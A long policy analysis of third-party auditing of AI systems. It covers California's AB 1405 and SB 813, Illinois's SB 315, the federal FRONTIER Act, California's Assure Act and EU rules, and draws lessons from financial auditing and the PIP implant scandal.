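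To register, an auditor pays a fee and discloses its certifications, the standards it uses and its basis for claiming that its methods work. The auditor may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. Many customers will see the number without the notice and may assume that the state has checked the auditor's competence.

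The law's conduct rules deal with several of the conflicts of interest that arise when companies choose and pay their auditors:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
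- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role closely involved with the subject of the audit.
- The team as a whole must have the knowledge and skills the audit requires.

The law doesn't treat reasonable pay from the client as a conflict of interest in itself. It also sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one company, so an auditor that depends on a single developer could still comply.

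Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the client a signed report covering the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any important gaps in access or evidence. This would stop an auditor from quietly ignoring documents that the company withheld. However, it doesn't require anyone to publish the report. A company could learn from the report that its auditor lacked essential evidence and tell the public only that an audit had taken place.

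Enforcement will depend mainly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Outsiders will rarely see enough of an audit to know it was poor. The client will see more, but has little reason to complain about a lenient auditor. The auditor's own staff may therefore be the best source of complaints, and the law forbids firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations.

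The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its requirements for independence and reports if they follow their profession's rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, and the board has experience disciplining professionals. But it may have little experience judging whether a test could detect a dangerous model.

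Running the registry may be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an agency estimate of $5–10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. If fees covered the whole cost and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000–100,000 a year. A firm that charged $1,950 for an audit, the lowest price listed in New York, would need to sell at least 26 audits a year to pay the fee. With 1,000 auditors, the fee would fall to $5,000–10,000. Unless many firms register or the state covers part of the cost, the registry could drive out small auditors.

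### SB 813 and the recognition of IVOs

SB 813 is more selective. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising IVOs. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, tests and methods. When writing the criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, controls conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses.

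An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. As with any fixed fee, the auditor will still hope that the client hires it again. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO, taking into account matters such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report every year on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence.

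To develop the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical. Including rival companies makes it harder for one company to shape the rules to suit its products, but all the companies might prefer rules that are easy to satisfy.

Both laws changed considerably before the governor signed them, and some descriptions of them are out of date. GovBuddy, for example, shows a summary of an abandoned version of SB 813 above the enacted text.

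| Subject | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the auditor registry | By 1 January 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Taking a job with the client | Not allowed until 12 months after the audit | Not allowed during the audit |
| Who recognises IVOs | The Attorney General, under an early plan for similar bodies; later a new state commission | The Government Operations Agency |
| Standards for AI systems | The commission writes minimum and advanced standards | The agency sets criteria for IVOs, drawing on existing standards |
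| Effect in a lawsuit | A court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless someone proves otherwise | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

The weaker rule on changing jobs is a real loss, because an auditor can now finish a favourable report and apply for a job with the client a few days later.

The change in how the law treats lawsuits looks like an improvement. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version in which certification by a private body would have protected developers when someone sued over injury or property damage, giving them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The enacted law gives them much less reason to do that, but also less reason to hire an IVO at all.

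Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. A draft federal bill would also license IVOs.

### Should standards or practice come first?

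The main dispute over AB 1405 was whether California should regulate AI auditors before anyone had agreed what a good audit was. The California Chamber of Commerce told a July 2025 hearing that the bill was "premature". It argued that if California opened a registry before clear standards existed, audits would vary in quality and people would stop trusting them, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The software industry group BSA objected that AB 1405, together with a separate bill requiring audits, would cut short the development of global standards.

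The California Board of Accountancy, which was less obviously trying to spare AI companies from scrutiny, raised similar concerns. It told the Senate Committee on Appropriations that the bill would probably lead to inconsistent audits and overlapping regulation. The board has an interest in protecting its own role, but its warning fits the state of the field. Two auditors could examine the same system by different methods, reach different conclusions and both comply with a rule to follow recognised standards where these exist.

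Supporters replied that standards develop as people do the work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the original bill, argued that the bill gave auditors and industry room to develop best practices as audits became more common. The analysis also credited New York's law on hiring software with creating much of the existing audit market, including firms such as Holistic AI and BABL AI.

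New York's experience supports only part of this argument. The law created demand for audits, and auditors entered the market to meet it. But many of them sell the pass-rate calculations that the law requires, and these leave out much of what the Northeastern University team examined at pymetrics. A standard that develops from this practice may reflect the cheapest way to comply.

The federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested a middle course in a 2024 report quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Because audits and technical standards were developing at the same time, it said, auditors without an agreed standard should show their work so that others can judge it. AB 1405 goes partway by requiring auditors to publish their procedures. But the law lets evidence of which procedures found real faults stay private, and the people who write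 standards need that evidence too.

The business groups wanted standards, but when SB 813 proposed a seven-member commission to write them, the Chamber opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Chamber argued that seven people couldn't have enough expertise across medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The objection to such a small commission was reasonable, but AI companies may release several generations of models in the time those bodies need to write a standard.

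Whether standards should come before audits depends on what an audit allows a company to do. If an audit only informs customers, a poor early one can mislead them, but others can learn from its mistakes. If passing an audit protects a company from lawsuits or lets it release a dangerous model, an early mistake could do much more harm, so standards should come first. By this test, California was right to drop the presumption in favour of certified developers while standards are immature.

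### The breast-implant scandal

A certifier can have official approval, follow the rules and still miss a serious fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it declared. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland, a government-designated notified body for medical devices, had assessed PIP's quality system for over a decade. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after women around the world had received the implants, and a French court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

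TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors concentrated on the company's quality procedures and documents. They did not test the implants or compare PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales, a comparison that could have revealed the fraud.

In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty under the rules then in force to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, but a certifier that only reviewed documents was unlikely to find such evidence. EU rules now require unannounced visits at least once every five years.

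AI certification could have the same weakness. A developer that knows when a certifier is coming could switch on a safety filter for the visit or leave a risky model off its list of models. Checking that list against the company's computing records could expose the missing model, much as comparing gel purchases with implant sales could have exposed PIP.

Designation gave TÜV Rheinland the authority to certify PIP, but it couldn't guarantee that each audit was thorough. Someone has to examine finished audits to ensure that.

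### How the PCAOB inspects financial auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for financial audits. Before 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. After accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the board through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its standards and budget. Public companies and securities dealers fund it through compulsory fees, so it doesn't have to win clients.

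Firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets must register with the board. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and other active firms at least once every three years. Inspectors select audits, read the auditors' working papers and question the staff. They also examine the firm's system for controlling the quality of its work.

The board publishes the serious faults that inspectors find in individual audits. But it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to improve, although its clients may never hear about the weaknesses. For serious violations, the board can fine firms, bar individuals from audit work or cancel a firm's registration.

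Inspectors regularly find audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The share of inspected audits with such faults is called the deficiency rate. A company's accounts can be correct even if its audit was deficient. The rate can also overstate how common faults are across a firm's audits, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. If they examined the 50 most difficult of a firm's 1,000 audits and found serious faults in 15, the deficiency rate would be 30%, but the rate across all 1,000 could be much lower. Inspecting a smaller random sample alongside the risky cases would give a fairer picture of the whole firm.

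### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the organisation could work as quickly as a private company. They also want several tiers of accreditation and separate endorsements for specialities, so an auditor might be approved to test models for biological risks but not to assess network security. In the meantime, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality.

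California's laws create only part of this system. The state will be able to recognise and suspend IVOs, but neither law requires routine inspections of finished audits. IVOs will write their own annual reports, and investigations of registered auditors will usually start with a complaint. The agency could add further checks through regulations. Random repeat checks would be valuable, since they were part of the reforms that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

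Inspections need not take many people. Suppose eight developers each have a yearly audit that takes 40 person-months, and inspectors repeat a tenth of the work. The inspections would take 32 person-months a year, or fewer than three full-time posts. It is harder to find inspectors who know enough to challenge METR or Apollo and don't work for them, their clients or their competitors.

Inspectors would also need the evidence behind each conclusion. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the necessary documentation for at least ten years, but frontier developers often keep sensitive evidence on their own premises. The developer could store a sealed copy that inspectors could open but the developer could not alter. The developer would also have to keep the version of the model that the auditor tested. Otherwise, an inspector who got a different result a year later couldn't tell whether the auditor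 had made a mistake or the model had changed.

If the government had to approve every standard and each approval took a year, auditors might have to use tests designed for models that companies had already replaced. The government could instead approve general duties, such as keeping evidence and disclosing gaps in access, and let the organisation update technical tests on its own. The government would still need the power to reject a test, because the companies and auditors with the most expertise would also have the most to gain from an easy one.

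Until such an organisation exists, public institutes could carry out a few trial inspections. The UK's AI Security Institute is large enough to do this and doesn't compete with private auditors for clients. But it has no regulatory power, so it would need permission from both the auditor and the developer.

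## Writing a legal duty to be audited

Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work can improve audits, but neither forces a reluctant company to hire an auditor. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, makes the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in either.

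A law requiring AI companies to be audited has to specify which companies it covers, what the auditor checks them against and how often. It must also specify who may do the audit, what the company has to show the auditor, who reads the report and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. The wording of each clause can determine whether the audit is informative. In Illinois, for example, an auditor could truthfully report that a developer kept all its safety promises, even if those promises were weak.

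### What SB 315 requires

The terms described here come from the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that both chambers of the Illinois General Assembly passed and sent to the governor.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". Such a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the duty by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells almost nothing would be exempt even if it had the most capable model in the world.

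The first audits are due in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. An audit that starts in December 2028 could therefore finish well into 2029, by which time the company may have replaced the audited models.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. Section 10 also requires a report with each new model and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore challenge such a statement even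 if the developer had followed its framework. The required audit doesn't cover the reporting of serious incidents or the protection of whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. No public body has to approve the auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. It sets no cooling-off period for people who move between developer and auditor, though the audit report must disclose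 the conflicts of interest of everyone involved.

The developer has to provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. This duty is much stronger than voluntary access, which a developer can withdraw. But the clause doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so a developer could argue that "materials" covers only documents, not interviews or tests of its models. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to show an inspector how they reached a conclusion.

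The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. These are the procedures and responsibilities that make staff follow the rules. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

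The state receives the same redacted copy. Another clause lets the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency request the report, but again "with redactions", so it seems to add nothing. Although the Act gives officials no routine way to get a full report, its drafters evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes, because it exempts any such copy from freedom-of-information requests. This is a serious weakness in SB 315, because a state official trying to decide whether a redaction was justified would know little more than any other reader. By contrast, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, METR could tell readers that it had seen the material.

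A developer that fails to have an audit, or doesn't comply with its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum first penalty is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately deep audit costs, so it gives a company little financial reason to buy an audit. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $3 million is less than three hours' sales, and the embarrassment of breaking the law may matter more than the penalty.

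### Checking a company against its own promises

SB 315's main limitation is that each company writes most of the rules for its own audit. Suppose two developers test whether their models help novices make a biological weapon. Developer A's framework forbids release if the model gives useful help in more than 1% of attempts, while developer B's sets the threshold at 20%. A releases a model that scored 2%, and B releases one that scored 15%. The auditor must report a deviation at A but can report that B complied, even though B's model gave useful help more than seven times as often.

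A developer can therefore pass most easily by promising little. If it undertakes to "apply safeguards that management considers appropriate", it can hardly break that promise. It can also weaken a promise before the auditor arrives. It must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, which will attract criticism, but the Act gives no agency the power to reject a framework as too weak.

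Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar objection to California's SB 53, which also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards, including minimum safety measures.

There are still good reasons for Illinois's approach. There is no agreed, detailed safety standard for frontier models yet, and one written into law in 2026 might require tests that are useless by 2028. Developers also know their systems better than a state emergency agency does. And an auditor can judge more confidently whether a company ran the test it promised than whether its model is safe enough.

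Checking only whether a developer kept its own promises can still be valuable. METR could find that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold only because Anthropic had set one. An audit under SB 315 could similarly expose a developer that skipped its own tests to meet a launch date. But the promises have to be specific enough for an auditor to tell whether they were broken. Requiring auditors to list every promise too vague to check would be an easy improvement, since it would penalise evasive drafting without making the state write a technical standard.

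### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

Illinois's audit requirement had several predecessors. In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047. Starting in 2026, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

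Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence of whether audits alone would have been acceptable, because much of the lobbying concerned legal liability and whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Safety groups, including Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, sponsored the bill.

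Newsom then convened experts to draw up a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 without an audit requirement. Amendments that July added yearly audits starting in 2030, but amendments in September removed them. The final law requires a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a company that makes little use of them can comply by saying so.

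Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the September amendments. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic had asked for the audit requirement to be removed, and it had other reasons to support a law that resembled its existing practice. OpenAI had urged Newsom to let companies comply by following the EU's code of practice or by working with the federal government. Trade groups objected to a separate set of rules for California.

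New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The bill introduced in March 2025 required an annual independent audit, but the final law does not. The version the legislature passed that June still required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted when comparing it favourably with SB 53. Later amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. The technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, its first election target.

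Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added an audit requirement. The bill still passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Illinois legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety group, The X Radio reports. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect company secrets. Legislators also delayed some duties, including the audit, until 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. But the audit requirement "remains contentious among some industry groups", according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. The requirement probably survived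 partly because companies have to prove only that they do what they already claim to do.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further by having some auditors judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. It would set up two kinds of check.

Developers with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Much of the wording matches SB 315, and the auditor would likewise check the company against its own framework. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them at least once a year, so companies could not promise less than those minimums. The auditor would also have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

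Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would assess whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

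This is an outside standard, but it is hard to apply. Suppose an IVO values a model's expected benefits at $50 billion and sees a 1% chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Competent IVOs could easily disagree by a factor of ten about this probability. Under this calculation, benefits to a company's customers can also offset risks to people who never use the model.

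The reporting procedures are stronger than the standard. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the proposed fixes are enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development or use.

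The public would see a redacted version of each IVO report, but officials could demand the full report and its supporting evidence. They could also challenge a redaction they thought too broad. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, so 90 days without an IVO could cost it $90 million.

The developer would still choose its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. The bill would partly offset this by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. As in DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms, the threat of this loss deters leniency only if someone is likely to discover the failure.

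The bill also gives licensed IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This would make it easier to recruit auditors, but it would also protect careless ones. The main deterrent to careless auditing would be the threat of losing a licence. A cap on damages would have been a less drastic solution.

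Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it licenses competing verifiers and doesn't fix one testing method in law. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. This delay sensibly allows for the shortage of auditors, but a Commerce Department that was slow or unwilling to issue licenses could postpone the duty indefinitely.

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

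### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

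If evaluators didn't need licences, experienced groups such as METR could start immediately instead of waiting for a new office to write rules and process applications. But the government would then have no licence to revoke when an evaluator did poor work. Requiring a court's approval protects a developer from a hasty or politically motivated order, though a judge would have to understand disputed technical evidence quickly, and a company would presumably know far more about its model than the government's lawyers.

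The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A weak federal law that overrides state law could leave developers with less oversight than they would otherwise face. Illinois's SB 315 lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress is not bound by that condition. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on auditing, transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50, though it would impose its own.

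A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered SB 315, the first audits in Illinois might not happen until 2030.

### California's Assure Act

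California took up the subject again with AB 1, the Assure Act, on 7 December 2026, the first day of its new legislative session. The bill would replace the yearly visit with evaluators who work inside the largest developers. The state would assign these evaluators, according to the bill summary *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

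This is the only one of the American proposals that takes the choice of evaluator away from the company. Pollution audits in Gujarat became much more accurate under a system that did the same, although it also changed the fees and added repeat checks. State assignment won't be enough if evaluators still depend on the developer for pay, future jobs or permission to publish.

AB 1 would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. An evaluator who found an urgent problem could therefore report it to an agency with the power to act on it.

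The bill's strongest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill also lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 315. A lower threshold makes sense if developers are learning to build equally capable models with less computing power.

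The table shows how much these choices matter. Each imaginary company in it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, has constant revenue and spending for three years, and puts all of its spending into frontier AI research and development.

| Imaginary company | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $10 billion a year, AI spending of $15 billion | Yearly audit | Yearly audit and licensed IVO | Embedded evaluators |
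| Revenue of $600 million a year, AI spending of $300 million | Yearly audit | Neither | Embedded evaluators |
| Revenue of $10 million a year, AI spending of $2 billion | No audit | Neither | Embedded evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act does not cover the last company because its revenue over three years is only $30 million. A spending test alone would cover it, and there is little reason to add a revenue test, since any company that can spend $2 billion a year on AI can afford an audit.

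California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring AB 1 along with the Secure AI Project and Encode AI. According to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom had asked a group of experts in September whether to require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and a companion bill, SB 27, carry out the recommendations in the group's report and in places go beyond them. SB 27 would require developers to publish independently verified monthly accounts of how they use their computing power. Both bills are only proposals, and California's earlier audit clauses show how much a bill can change before it becomes law.

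### Where companies and campaigners stand

Few of those involved now object to outside scrutiny as such. They disagree about who should control it.

OpenAI has generally preferred federal rules to state ones. It has pledged to the White House to hire an auditor and has voluntarily brought in four outside organisations, but it could still oppose a particular state's mandate. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both of California's new bills, that his colleague Leo Gao is excited about them, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. These personal views don't commit either company.

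Anthropic has been more willing to support state laws, but it has also tried to shape their terms. A company that already pays for outside evaluation has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, and just as much reason to want flexible audit standards and broad redaction rights. Its support for "mandatory audits" therefore means little until it says which clauses it would accept.

Industry groups stress the cost of complying with rules that differ between states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as part of an "emerging patchwork". The complaint is reasonable where states define the same thing differently, but it is weaker against SB 315 because Illinois largely copied other states' definitions and developers could use one thorough audit to satisfy several states.

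Safety advocates mostly want an outside standard and a regulator that can act on audit findings. Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators also signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Some signatories would gain work from an audit mandate, but strict standards would also exclude their less competent rivals.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act relies less on outside assessment than its reputation suggests. It divides high-risk systems into two groups with different procedures.

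One group covers eight sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. In seven of the eight, the provider assesses its own system. The exception is biometrics, which includes remote facial recognition and software that infers people's emotions. A notified body must assess a biometric system unless the provider fully applies official European standards or equivalent specifications, in which case the provider may assess it. Outside assessment will therefore become less common as these standards appear. If police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use the system, a public supervisory authority carries out any outside assessment instead of a notified body.

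The other group is AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. AI that affects a product's safety generally counts as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment. The notified body then examines the AI as part of that assessment. Its certificate lasts up to five years, compared with four for a biometric system, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

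Under these rules, developers of hiring software in the EU will be able to do the assessment themselves, whereas New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of the hiring software they use. But the EU assessment covers much more, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" package moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the standards were late. The delay gives notified bodies time to prepare, but it also means many developers will face no European assessment duty before Illinois's audits begin.

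Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has to evaluate it and reduce that risk. The Act doesn't specifically require an outside evaluator. That requirement is in the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined to.

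Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the external test by showing that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search.

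The exception for similar models means developers don't have to repeat expensive tests after every minor update. But the developer compares the models itself, and it might miss an unexpected new capability. A company that relies on either exception has to justify its decision to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can at least question it.

The code requires model evaluations, which are narrower than an audit of the company. A signatory could pass every external test without an outsider checking whether managers had followed its safety policy. Under SB 315, by contrast, an auditor could confirm that managers had followed the policy without testing a model. A developer subject to both would face a more complete examination than either provides alone.

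The EU can impose much larger fines for breaking its general-purpose AI rules, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, about a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a single repeat violation. Because the code is voluntary, a company would be fined only for breaching the Act, and one that refused an external evaluation could try to show that it had complied with the Act in some other way.

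### Alternatives to a mandate

A government can also encourage audits without ordering every large developer to have one. It could refuse to buy AI from unaudited companies, require developers to carry insurance, or offer legal protection to those that pass.

**Procurement rules** are probably the quickest to introduce, because a government can often set conditions for its suppliers without a new regulatory law. As a customer, it can name acceptable auditors and insist on reading the full report. A $200 million contract would easily justify a $1 million audit. But the contract might not persuade a company with $10 billion in revenue to reveal something that could delay its next model, since it would be only 2% of the company's sales. Procurement audits also tend to focus on the product the government is buying, so they could miss a more dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.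 And a government that badly wants the best model may waive its conditions.

**Insurance conditions** would have the insurer require an audit. A law could require frontier developers to carry, say, $1 billion of cover for harm to other people, much as drivers must have car insurance. Insurers could then charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Without such a law, a rich developer can go uninsured. An insurer would still have little reason to prevent damage beyond the $1 billion it covers. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harm, and if none would sell the required policy, the law would in effect ban frontier development. A public insurer of last resort could prevent that, but taxpayers would then bear part of the risk.

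Liability protection gives developers the strongest financial reason to volunteer for audits. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $50 million. If an audit certificate halved its chance of losing, the company would save an average of $25 million a year, far more than the cost of a $1 million audit. The same saving would give it a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor. People harmed by a certified model would also recover less money on average, even though they had no say in choosing the auditor.

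The harm this does depends on how strong the protection is. California's SB 813 is a reasonable compromise because it treats an audit only as evidence. A thorough audit can help a careful developer, but an injured person can still show that the auditor missed something obvious.

These measures can improve a mandate. A government buyer could demand a deeper audit than the legal minimum, and an insurer could reward a good result with a lower premium. But without a mandate, a developer could still refuse an audit if it sells nothing to the government, can pay its own losses and would rather risk a lawsuit than let an auditor in.

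## Enforcing the duty and checking that real audits follow

In July 2023 New York City began requiring employers to have their hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results. That autumn, researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, and outsiders can't check that decision.

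The EU's yearly audits of large online platforms avoid this problem because the European Commission publicly names the platforms that must be audited. But the auditors' opinions are harder to interpret.

### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The law leaves out age and disability. The auditor calculates each group's pass rate or, if the tool gives scores, the share of the group that scores above the overall median. A group's "impact ratio" is its rate divided by that of the most successful group.

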